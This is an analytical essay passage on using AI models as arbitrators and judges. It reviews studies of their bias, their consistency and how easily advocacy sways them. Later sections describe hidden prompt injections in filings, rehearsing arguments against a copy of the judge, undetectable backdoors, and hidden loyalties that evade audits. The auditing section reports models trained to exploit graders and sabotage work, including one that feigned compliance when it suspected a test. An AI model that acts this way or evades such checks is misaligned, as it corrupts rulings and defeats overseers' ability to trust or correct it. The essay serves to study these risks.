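American law can make an insurer pay extra damages for handling a claim in bad faith, and Legal Tech Monitor lists that liability among the obstacles to AI arbitration, along with bias, appeals and consent. An insurer's chief lawyer who would gladly let AI decide a $50,000 case still has to consider how a jury would react to learning that a machine had rejected a policyholder's claim.

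Competitors have been cautious too. Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026 that JAMS, another large American arbitration provider, offered AI transcription and had issued guidelines only for cases that involve AI systems. Using AI to transcribe hearings saves less money than using it to draft awards, but parties are unlikely to ask a court to annul an award because of it.

The American Arbitration Association answers doubts about AI by pointing to users' experience. Its *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey, published with the legal research company Jus Mundi in September 2026, in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. Using AI may have caused the trust, as the title implies, but it is just as plausible that people who trusted AI were the first to use it. In either case, a lawyer who relies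 on a model to search for precedents may still not want it to decide her client's case.

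## How well do AI models judge, and can a party sway them?

Nobody can say how often an AI model decides legal disputes correctly, because there is no established set of right answers to check its rulings against. Competent lawyers disagree about the hardest disputes, and a judge who settles one doesn't prove the losing side wrong.

Some researchers instead count how often a model agrees with human judges, and others check whether it gives the same ruling twice. As in the Polymarket test, neither measure shows how often the model is right. The most informative tests change one fact that should not matter, such as whether the defendant is likeable, and check whether the ruling changes. These tests need invented cases because no real court hears two versions of the same dispute. Invented cases also keep a model from scoring well just because the real outcome was in its training data.

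### A simulated war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran a test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reusing an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had carried out with 31 American federal judges and later with 91 law students. In the experiment's case, a trial court has convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes because he supplied an army whose soldiers committed them. He appeals on the ground that he never specifically directed his help toward the crimes, and the question is whether the law requires that.

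The experiment varied the officer and the precedent in the case file. The officer was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the court and showed no remorse. The designers considered this difference legally irrelevant. The file contained one of two real precedents, holding either that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports the conviction, or that it is necessary, which supports overturning it. Neither precedent was binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it.

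GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of them. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the rates and differences Posner and Saran report.

| Officer | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repentant | Conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
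| Unrepentant | Conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Repentant | Reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unrepentant | Reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Where the precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld it every time for the unrepentant officer but only 40% of the time for the repentant one. GPT-4o and the students hardly distinguished between the two men. Most of the gap between the model and the judges comes from the first row.

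GPT-4o followed precedent less faithfully than that row suggests. When the precedent supported reversal, it still upheld about three convictions in four. Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward affirming, perhaps because most real appeals fail. Oddly, the judges upheld more convictions when the precedent supported reversal than when it supported affirming, but this may be chance, since each version had fewer than eight judges on average.

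None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so an appeal court could not have found the bias by reading them. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, though they had only an hour for the whole task. GPT-4o never contradicted itself in this way.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o judge more like the humans. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the officer's later good works but dismissed them. When they asked it to adopt various legal philosophies, it upheld the conviction under every one. But changing its assigned role was enough to make an irrelevant fact affect its answers. Asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of as a judge, it agreed with the conviction significantly more often if the officer was repentant, which is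 the reverse of the judges' bias and hard to defend on any theory of law.

The pair then ran 14 further tests on GPT-4o and six other models, at various randomness settings. In 12 of them the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', but not always close. Gemini 3 Pro's rates, for example, differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60. The two exceptions both came from GPT-4.1, which followed the precedent at one randomness setting and tended to go against it at another. A party normally couldn't find out which setting the operator had chosen.

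### Is the stricter judge the better one?

Legal theorists were arguing about this long before language models existed. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* explains that a "formalist" judge follows legal rules strictly, while a "realist" judge also responds to considerations such as fairness or sympathy. By the formalist standard, GPT-4o did better than the human judges.

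Kieffaber (2026) argues in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as written, would have to welcome a machine that did this better than the typical federal judge. He imagines a country where a state-run model decides cases and also tells people in advance how it would rule. Kieffaber also co-wrote *We Built Judge.AI*, which promoted Arbitrus.ai.

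Posner and Saran reply that GPT-4o judged like the students, so if judging that way makes it better than the professionals, the students are better too, which few people believe. This argument proves less than they suggest, because students could be better at applying one precedent to one file in an hour and still be worse at everything else a judge does. The students also reasoned differently from GPT-4o, since 63% of them discussed policy and the model never did.

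Their stronger argument is that people who write rules can't foresee every case, so a judge who sometimes bends a rule can prevent an absurd result. They give the example of bail in New York, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee. Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that a statistical model could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime, partly because judges also weighed the seriousness of the charge and public safety. No experiment can settle whether those judges were disobeying the statute, as a formalist would say, or correcting one that was too narrow, as a realist would.

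A strict model protects someone who has a good case but an unpleasant manner. It gives less protection to a customer who has broken a harsh term in a contract she had no chance to negotiate, and companies write most such contracts.

### An ordinary case and newer models

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) turned to a more common kind of case than a war crimes appeal, a car accident, using materials that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is badly hurt while her friend is driving. Her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

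Some participants had to follow a Wyoming rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The others had to follow a looser South Dakota standard, which picks the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took that to mean the state where both friends lived. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

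The judges followed the law, as the designers defined it, 52% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. Older or smaller models did worse: 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for GPT-4o, 79% for o4-mini, 75% for Llama 4 Maverick, and 50% for both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where the friends lived, which was right under the standard but wrong under the rule.

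The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran think that many were unwilling to deny a disfigured woman full compensation. They also think that some departures from the law may not have been errors, because the South Dakota standard lets a judge weigh several connections to each state. The true gap between GPT-5 and the judges is therefore probably smaller than 48 points. The Wyoming rule gives judges much less discretion, yet only a third applied the cap when that rule required it for a sympathetic woman's damages. Very few judges had that version of the case, however.

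GPT-5's perfect score shows that a good model can find the answer when the law provides one and the facts are settled. But disputes over things like a used laptop or a leaking roof are usually about the facts.

### Deciding who is telling the truth

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025) presented accusations of sexual assault to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, repeating an earlier experiment with human mock jurors. The cases varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations, and whether the accuser had waited 5, 20 or 35 years to report. Across 2,304 responses, the models estimated the probability of guilt at 64% on average, compared with 59% for the humans. But they returned guilty verdicts in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for the humans.

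The models found the accusation slightly more believable but convicted less than half as often, so they must have required more certainty before convicting. Many lawyers would approve of that in a criminal trial, but in a dispute over $1,000, where the more probable story should normally win, the same caution would deny payment to claimants who deserve it. The two versions of Claude that split over a disputed card payment had a similar disagreement about how much the customer had to prove.

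Like the humans, the models were biased against White defendants and more inclined to believe several allegations than one. They also gave real weight to the delay, which the humans did not, and assigned more guilt when the accuser had reported sooner. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models showed less of a halo effect (letting one good quality influence the whole judgment) than people did, but were more inclined to think well of someone for being a victim. Results varied between models and from run to run. A model that replaces a judge therefore brings a different but overlapping set of biases, which the parties' lawyers have had much less practice at spotting.

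### Same case, different ruling

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* sets a reasonable minimum for legal decisions: a system should not change its conclusion because someone presents the information in a different order or adds an assessment step. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, whom Posner and Saran cite, had three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5) decide which of two parties should win. Even with the randomness setting at zero, some models changed their answers to as many as half of the questions when asked them again.

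Newer models answer more consistently. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges had split on each one, so no answer was plainly right. When large commercial models saw only the facts and the legal question, they gave their usual answer between 89% and 97% of the time.

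Then Suttle and Lillis added advocates. Four models of differing skill wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides, and 20 judge set-ups ruled on random pairings. Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so a judge that responded only to the merits would have let each win about half its cases. Instead the better advocate typically won between 58% and 71%, depending on the judge. The table gives the results for the widest gap in skill, for a swap in the order of the parties, and for a one-sided argument against the answer the judge had first given. ("Open" models are those that anyone can download.)

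| Type of judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Ruling changes when parties swap places | Ruling changes after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial | 66–79% | 11–18% | 7–19% |
| Large open | 78–90% | 16–26% | 74–93% |
| Small commercial | 63–85% | 22–58% | 29–82% |
| Small open | 71–72% | 28–38% | 72–86% |

The second column of figures is the most troubling, because there is no legal reason for the party named first to win. Even with the best models, the order of the parties changed the outcome in at least one close case in nine. An operator could detect the problem by running every case in both orders, at twice the cost, but would still have to decide who wins when the answers differ.

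The other two columns are harder to interpret, because a good judge should respond to good arguments and some of the advocates' success came from substance. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case, that advocate beat an identical one without the summary in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The small models in the table may look resistant to advocacy only because they can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. One of them changed 58% of its rulings when the parties swapped places.

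But the models also responded to something that people don't see or don't value. Two law graduates compared pairs of the same arguments, and neither ranked GPT-4o as the worst advocate, while the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so human experts are not a very reliable standard either. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges in the same way, but a good barrister surely sways them too.

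Procedure can make a model easier to sway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 11–18% of trials when it read an argument against its first answer without being reminded of that answer. It did so in 55–66% of trials when the same argument was presented as a reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to models' trained tendency to please the user. The result supports the AI Arbitrator's practice of not showing the parties the draft award, since a party who could reply to the draft would be arguing with the model when it is easiest to sway.

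### Hidden instructions and false explanations

A party can also cheat by hiding instructions in a document that tell the model what to conclude, in text that the model processes but a person would not notice. Job applicants have hidden such instructions in their résumés, and researchers have hidden them in papers that they expected an AI to review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports a success rate of 98.6% across different models. That figure is for models from mid-2025 or earlier, and for reviews of papers rather than legal rulings.

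A party can try to manipulate an AI judge in the same way through a legal filing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a grant application as a document controlled by a potential adversary, which is also true of every statement of claim. It proposes converting each document to a standard form before the model reads it and recording any attempt at manipulation, but it treats defence as an open research problem. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) counts such attacks among the risks to the integrity of legal processes. Cleaning up the documents can't prevent every attack, because the message that won Freysa's prize fund had nothing hidden in it.

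Courts have an advantage over journals and employers in catching hidden instructions, because the other side receives a copy of the filing and has good reason to search it. A hidden instruction also stays in the file as evidence of fraud, and it has few honest explanations.

A party can sway an AI judge by adding a false but plausible explanation to a wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges that can read images as well as text. The judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible justification. They accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when shown alone, compared with 10% when the added text offered no real support.

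Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification in that experiment. An earlier one, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), found that persuasive language raised the marks that 14 AI judges gave to wrong solutions in mathematics. GPT-4o was least affected, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. Both experiments used questions with known answers, so the judges' errors could be detected. A contractor's persuasive but false account of why a roof leaks may sway a model in the same way, with no known answer to check the ruling against. The owner's reply should reduce this risk, but the owner may not reply or may not know enough about roofs to find the flaw.

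### A preference for AI-written text

An honest party can put herself at a disadvantage by writing her own statement instead of having an AI write it. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gave five models two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose as if the descriptions were of different items. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the models chose it 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. People who did not know which version was AI-written chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time.

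The human figures come from 13 research assistants, so they are rough, but the 53-point gap on products is too large for the small sample alone to explain. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questioned whether the models were responding to AI authorship, since nothing in the text identified it as AI-written. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, pointed out that experts had typically written the human versions of the product descriptions and abstracts, so the models were not just preferring competent prose. A litigant is equally disadvantaged whether the model favours AI authorship or a style that AI happens to use.

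Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model favoured its own writing. Models preferred their own text by an extra 1.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, while their preference for AI text in general was many times larger. A party therefore doesn't need to know which model will judge the case, because almost any capable model will produce prose that the judge likes.

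Nobody in this exchange tested legal filings, and the models they used date from 2024 or earlier. If the bias carries over, the cheap remedy is for everyone to have a model write for them. Laurito and colleagues call the price of that help, which people must pay to avoid discrimination, a "gate tax". Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that the tax would not be the same for everyone. Their weakest advocate was GPT-4o and their strongest was the newer GPT-5.1, so a customer with an old free model could still lose to a company with the latest one.

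### Rehearsing against a copy of the judge

A party can have an AI model decide the same case a thousand times before the real hearing and keep the version of its argument that won. Lawyers can't do this with a human judge, so they read past rulings and stage mock trials. If the enforcer uses an open model, an opponent can download it and practice in private. If the enforcer uses a commercial model, the opponent can usually rent the same one and lacks only the enforcer's instructions. Parties can already buy a lawful, limited form of rehearsal through Fortuna's forecasts and the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator.

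Suppose a company's case is weak, and only a share p of the possible drafts of its argument would win. If the company tries n drafts chosen at random, the chance that it finds at least one winner is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each draft of a weak case has an independent 1% chance of persuading an AI judge, a party that tries a hundred drafts has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and a party that tries a thousand is almost certain to. An opponent who writes one honest draft of an equally weak case has a 1% chance.

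The real advantage would be smaller. The company has to guess what the other side will file, the same draft may win on one run and lose on the next, and the operator may change the model. The company can partly make up for this by testing each draft against many imagined replies and keeping the one that wins most often. At ten cents a run, 10,000 runs would cost $1,000. That wouldn't be worth spending to defend a single $60 card charge, but spread over 5,000 such disputes it would come to 20 cents each.

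What a company learns about swaying one model should partly carry over if that model is replaced with another. Żatuchin found that models prefer similar prose, and the AI judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment largely agreed on which advocate was worst. Open models are the easiest to copy, and all four of the large open set-ups in that experiment changed their ruling in about three quarters or more of the trials with a one-sided argument. Suttle and Lillis expect institutions to prefer open models, partly for security.

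Rehearsing with a copy of the judge gains a party little when the law is clear. GPT-5 ruled the same way on the car accident in every run, even after Posner and Saran reworded its instructions, though they were not trying to persuade it to make a mistake. In such a case the copy is also useful to the weaker party, because a customer could ask it whether her claim is any good before she pays to file, much as in Kieffaber's imaginary country. She can rehearse a close case too, but only for her one dispute, while the company improves the same template with every case it fights.

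Human judges, the alternative, also have large failings. The federal judges upheld one officer's conviction 100% of the time and the other's 40% of the time under the same law, and *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* notes that training judges out of implicit bias usually works for only a few hours or days. But these biases are hard to exploit on a large scale, because they differ from judge to judge and a judge would notice the tenth version of the same argument. Someone with a clear legal right and an unappealing story is probably safer with a model like GPT-5. A human may well be safer in a close dispute with a company that can rehearse its arguments on its own copy of the AI judge, although none of these experiments measured how much rehearsing helps.

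## Who could bend an AI enforcer, and would anyone find out?

Someone who controls the enforcer, or supplies most of its business, may not have to persuade it, unlike a party that rehearses its arguments. Economists have studied this problem in human judges for decades, mostly by asking who pays the judges.

### Why a private judge might be fair

A private judge who earns fees only when people choose him has a reason to be impartial, as William Landes and Richard Posner argued in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979). Two merchants who might quarrel must both accept him, and neither will accept a judge with a reputation for favouring the other.

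The argument holds only if both sides have a say in choosing the judge and know the judge's record. Landes and Posner pointed out that English courts once competed for litigants' fees, but because the plaintiff chose the court, the competition gave courts a reason to favour plaintiffs. Rule saw the same problem in the scheme for resolving disputes over internet domain names.

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked what would keep a private judge honest if his victims could not warn other people. Their model draws on the trade fairs of medieval Champagne, where no state could make a merchant pay once he had gone home. (Almendares (2025), in a review titled *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes doubts that the medieval "law merchant" existed as a legal code, but the mathematics doesn't depend on it.) A judge keeps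 a list of unpaid judgments. Before each deal, traders pay him to check their partner's record, and they shun anyone on the list.

A corrupt judge could threaten to put an honest trader on the list unless the trader pays him. Let an honest deal be worth 1, and let Q be the cost of checking a partner's record. Let α, which is more than 1, be what a trader would get by cheating an honest partner. Finally, let δ be the present value of 1 received a round later. Traders will refuse to pay the judge if

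α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1) ÷ (1 − δ).

A trader who pays once expects the judge to take everything in every later round. His best plan is then to cheat his current partner and leave, which earns him at most α − Q. A trader who refuses loses the current deal but keeps all the later ones, each worth 1 − Q. The condition holds when those later deals are worth at least as much as cheating and leaving. The judge then gains nothing from the threat and loses a fee.

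Suppose Q is 0.5 and δ is 0.8, so that all future rounds together count four times as much as the current one. The right-hand side is 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, so traders will defy the judge if cheating earns no more than 2.5 times as much as an honest deal. If they trade less often and δ falls to 0.6, the limit drops to 1.25. Milgrom and colleagues give three numerical examples of markets that work with an honest judge. All three fail this stricter condition, though each would pass if its merchants traded somewhat more often.

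The condition covers extortion, which the victim has a reason to resist. Milgrom and colleagues thought it was harder to stop a trader from bribing the judge to hide a genuine unpaid judgment, because the trader and the judge can share the gain. They left that problem open.

A cruder calculation shows how large a bribe of that kind must be. If a judge expects future fees worth F and would lose them all if caught, and the chance of being caught is q, a bribe tempts him only if it exceeds q × F. With $40,000 in future fees, the bribe must exceed $40,000 if detection is certain, but only $2,000 if the chance of detection is 5%. A bond that he forfeits if caught would increase his potential loss, but not the chance of catching him. An AI enforcer's fees go to the companies behind the model, so the prospect of losing business can deter those companies from misconduct, but only if somebody can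 discover what they did.

### The National Arbitration Forum

In the 2000s the National Arbitration Forum, a company in Minnesota, ran almost all mass arbitration of consumer debts in the United States. Card companies and debt buyers wrote arbitration into their contracts and filed nearly all the claims. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, examined about 19,000 of the Forum's California cases that reached an arbitrator and found that consumers lost 94% of them. Nine tenths of the cases went to 28 arbitrators, and the busiest handled as many as 68 in a day.

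Many of the people a card company pursues do owe the money, and most never respond, so a 94% loss rate doesn't prove bias. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee (2012) argued that there was insufficient evidence that consumers fared better in court.

*Arbitration Abuse* (2009), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Domestic Policy Subcommittee, provides stronger evidence. It compares 230 claims by one debt buyer that were identical except for the debtor, the amount and the date of default. Two arbitrators dismissed all 58 of their cases, while three others awarded the full amount in all 172 of theirs. In 112 of those 172, the debt buyer had taken more than 120 days to notify the debtor, which was a ground for dismissal under the Forum's own rules. The staff picked some of the files because they knew how the arbitrator had ruled, so the proportions mean little,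 but the debtors' results clearly depended on which arbitrator they got.

The Forum's staff assigned the cases, and a creditor could remove an arbitrator with a form letter that gave no real reason. One arbitrator in Maine who dismissed many defective claims stopped receiving cases there. The Forum said a new rule excluded him because he was not a Maine lawyer.

In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the Forum for hiding financial ties to collection agencies, according to MPR News' *'Neutral' credit dispute arbitrator to cease operations* (2009). She alleged that the Forum shared owners with three collection companies that filed more than half of its claims. The Forum denied the allegations but settled within a week. It agreed to stop administering consumer and employment arbitrations on 24 July (Ballard Spahr, *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business*, 2009)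 but kept handling domain-name disputes.

The 230 claims were decided before the alleged change of ownership, so the creditors' repeat business was probably enough to produce the pattern without a secret deal.

### How competition can tilt every arbitrator

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, measured the advantage of repeat players in 4,699 disputes between American investors and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator draws up a random list of possible arbitrators, and each side strikes the names it dislikes and ranks the rest. Arbitrators are paid only if they get the case.

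Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to get a case than consumer-friendly ones on the same kind of list. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, the names they struck from the list would balance out and there would be no such gap. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less in the median case.

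Competition for work can make the problem worse. In Egan and colleagues' model, arbitrators slant their rulings toward brokerage firms because firms track arbitrators' records and investors don't. Even an investor who knows every record can only reject the worst arbitrators, and all the others also favor the firms. The model implies that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by $60,000, with 40% of the increase coming from arbitrators no longer slanting their rulings. It also implies that doubling arbitrators' pay, a reform meant to help consumers, would lower the average award by $45,000 because arbitrators would compete harder to please the firms. These dollar figures are less certain than the 50% figure because they depend on the model's assumptions.

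Consumers can gain a repeat player's knowledge by hiring a lawyer who often handles arbitrations. *Arbitration Nation Data from Four Providers* (2022) found that arbitration favours businesses that appear often, but that law firms that regularly represent plaintiffs also do well. Egan and colleagues found that brokerage firms' advantage shrank when the investor's lawyer specialized in arbitration. Hiring such a lawyer makes sense for a claim of $240,000, but not for one of $60.

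If companies choose which AI model decides their customers' complaints, competition for contracts could push suppliers toward models that favor those companies. This could happen without anyone ordering a model to be unfair, if a supplier kept whichever version won the most contracts. Comparing the models with one another would not reveal a bias they all shared.

### Who has influence, and what traces they leave

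Suppose a customer disputes a card charge, and the card company's contract says that a particular AI model will decide. The table lists who could influence the ruling.

| Source of influence | Possible gain | Likely trace | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Rulings that favour itself, its investors or a paying client | Training data and records, employees who know | Developer |
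| Operator who writes its instructions | More business from companies | Current and past instructions | Operator |
| Company that names it in contracts | Fewer lost disputes | Internal comparisons of models | Company |
| Intruder | One large award, or rulings to sell | Access logs, altered files | Operator or developer |
| The model itself | No money, but perhaps some goal acquired in training | Patterns across many rulings | Whoever can collect the rulings |

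A model's developer could influence the most AI enforcers, because many operators may use the same model. For example, the American Arbitration Association's tool runs on OpenAI's models, so any bias in those models would carry over to the tool unless further training removed it.

An operator can bias rulings by adding one sentence to the AI's instructions, such as one requiring customers to prove that they did not authorize a charge. A customer who could read that sentence would have clear evidence of the bias. But the operator could delete it after a week without being detected, unless someone outside the operator's control keeps a dated copy of the instructions.

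The company that writes the contract may be able to favor itself without tampering with a model, by choosing one that already tends to rule its way. In the test on 99 of Lemon's disputes, ChatGPT ruled for the customer in 3 cases and one version of Claude in 14. At those rates, a company with 10,000 similar disputes would lose about 1,100 fewer of them by naming ChatGPT instead of that version of Claude. It could privately compare models on its own old cases, much as brokerage firms are said to keep internal rankings of arbitrators. A customer who later inspected the chosen model would find nothing wrong with it.

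Altering a finished model changes the digital fingerprint of its files, so an operator who recorded the original fingerprint can detect the tampering. This check doesn't help if an intruder corrupted the training data, because the operator would have recorded the fingerprint of a model that was already corrupted.

Finally, training can bias a model without anyone intending it, leaving no payment, email or accomplice for an investigator to find. It can give the model a preference for AI-written text, for example. It might also give the model a concealed goal of its own, which could include siding with other AI systems.

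A hidden loyalty is a concealed tendency to favour a particular person, company or AI system, whoever or whatever put it there. In most rows of the table, the party under suspicion would hold the evidence of a hidden loyalty, while the customer usually has only the ruling.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with the key change a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some models a buyer has no feasible way to find one.

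"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the firm can get any rejected application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to applicants. A dishonest developer of an AI enforcer could sell favourable rulings in the same way.

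Suppose first that the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. The firm can then put a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject") by adding a check for a digital signature hidden in the small details of the application. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as bitcoin payments do.

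If the bank can read the entire model, it might notice the added check. For two simple types of model, however, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid the backdoor from a buyer with full access to the model and its training data. The firm follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. To tell these from genuine random numbers, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems for which computer scientists know no fast method. The guarantee would fail if somebody found one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) removes that limit for some networks, with backdoors that no amount of computing power can detect. It also notes that other researchers have extended Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 result to language models under stronger assumptions.

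This shows that a clean test result can't rule out a backdoor, even if the testers are highly skilled. It isn't evidence that any commercial language model contains one.

A court could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. To use the backdoor, whoever holds the key has to submit a specially altered document. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that makes small random changes to each input before the model reads it, which can stop the alteration from working. For legal filings, this might mean rounding the amounts and rewording the statements. The defence can fail if the developer knows in advance what kind of change to expect.

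The developer could also prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training and didn't rig the random numbers used in it. But this works only if the buyer can specify the training exactly, and most buyers hire a developer because they can't. A little extra training by the buyer may not remove the signature-based backdoor either.

### What auditors have found so far

Auditors have done better when a model's hidden aim was less perfectly concealed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to secretly exploit flaws in the automated graders that score models during training. Four teams then searched for this aim without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found it. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. A customer who loses a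 case before an AI enforcer may not even be able to question the model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with its best tool, which generated many different prompts. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than the prompt generator. The investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses each time, so a real audit could easily do worse. But the investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might find more.

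*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a biased judge. The researchers trained small open models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Standard questioning techniques found none of these loyalties unless the auditor already knew who benefited, and seldom worked even then. Checking the training data worked better. A monitoring model picked out suspicious examples even when they made up a small share of the data.

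These results are somewhat less discouraging for court cases, because a litigant already knows which party the model might favour. If the operator cooperates, it can run her case through the model several times with the card company's real name and several times with an invented one. A consistent difference in the rulings would be strong evidence of favouritism. But the test would miss a model that recognizes the company from the wording of its contract, or one that favours it only when a million dollars is at stake.

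An audit can also collect the evidence and still overlook it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter version of Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. A human researcher working with an automated auditor correctly sorted all five within two hours. The automated auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the software dropped that evidence when it summarized about 2,100 transcripts. An arbitration provider that publishes only average win rates could similarly miss an AI arbitrator that favors one party in rare cases. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that conceal their aims.

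### When a model suspects a test

All these audits assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but models sometimes express suspicion that they are being tested. In one transcript from the sabotage experiment, an employee pressed a saboteur model to release another AI model without authorization. The saboteur considered whether the request was a test, reasoned that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later, and refused.

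The auditor caught the model by reading that reasoning. The refusal alone would have looked like good behaviour. If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, the auditor can't tell whether it would behave as well in a case it believed was real. Treutlein and colleagues leave the problem of saboteurs that recognize tests to future work.

Tests of an AI enforcer may be easier to disguise, because a dispute over a leaking roof looks like its ordinary work, while a staged chance to sabotage a company looks unusual. An operator could mix altered copies of old cases with the new ones. The copies would have to be convincing, though, since a capable model might notice that a large company in the file doesn't seem to exist.

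### Not observed, unlikely, ruled out

An operator that says "our audits found no bias" could mean that nobody observed any, that bias is unlikely, or that the audits ruled it out, and these claims need very different evidence.

Suppose an auditor has the model decide 300 disputes twice, once with the card company's name and once with an invented one, and no ruling changes. By a standard rule of thumb, the auditor can be 95% confident that the name changes the result in fewer than 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, of such disputes. If the model decides 100,000 disputes a year, the name could still cause up to 1,000 wrong rulings. This limit holds only if the sample resembles the real caseload and the model behaves the same way in the test as in real cases.

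To conclude that bias is unlikely, the auditor also has to estimate how likely it was beforehand and how often the audit would have caught it. Let p be the chance that the model has a hidden loyalty and d the chance that the audit exposes such a model. If the audit never accuses an innocent model, a clean result lowers the chance from p to

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd).

The table starts from a 10% chance, chosen only for illustration, and borrows detection rates from the experiments.

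| Audit | Chance of exposing a loyalty | Chance of a loyalty after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Best AuditBench tool | 58% | 4.5% |
| Plain chat in AuditBench | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool, if a disloyal model spots 90% of tests and hides | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| Questioning in Lamerton and Roger's test, beneficiary unknown | 0% | 10% |

The 90% in the third row is also only an illustration. If a disloyal model recognized 90% of the tests and behaved well in all of those, a clean audit would be almost no evidence that the model was loyal.

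To rule out bias, the auditor would need an inspection that could detect any hidden loyalty. Nobody has one for today's language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no feasible inspection could do this for some simpler models.

### What people can learn about a human judge

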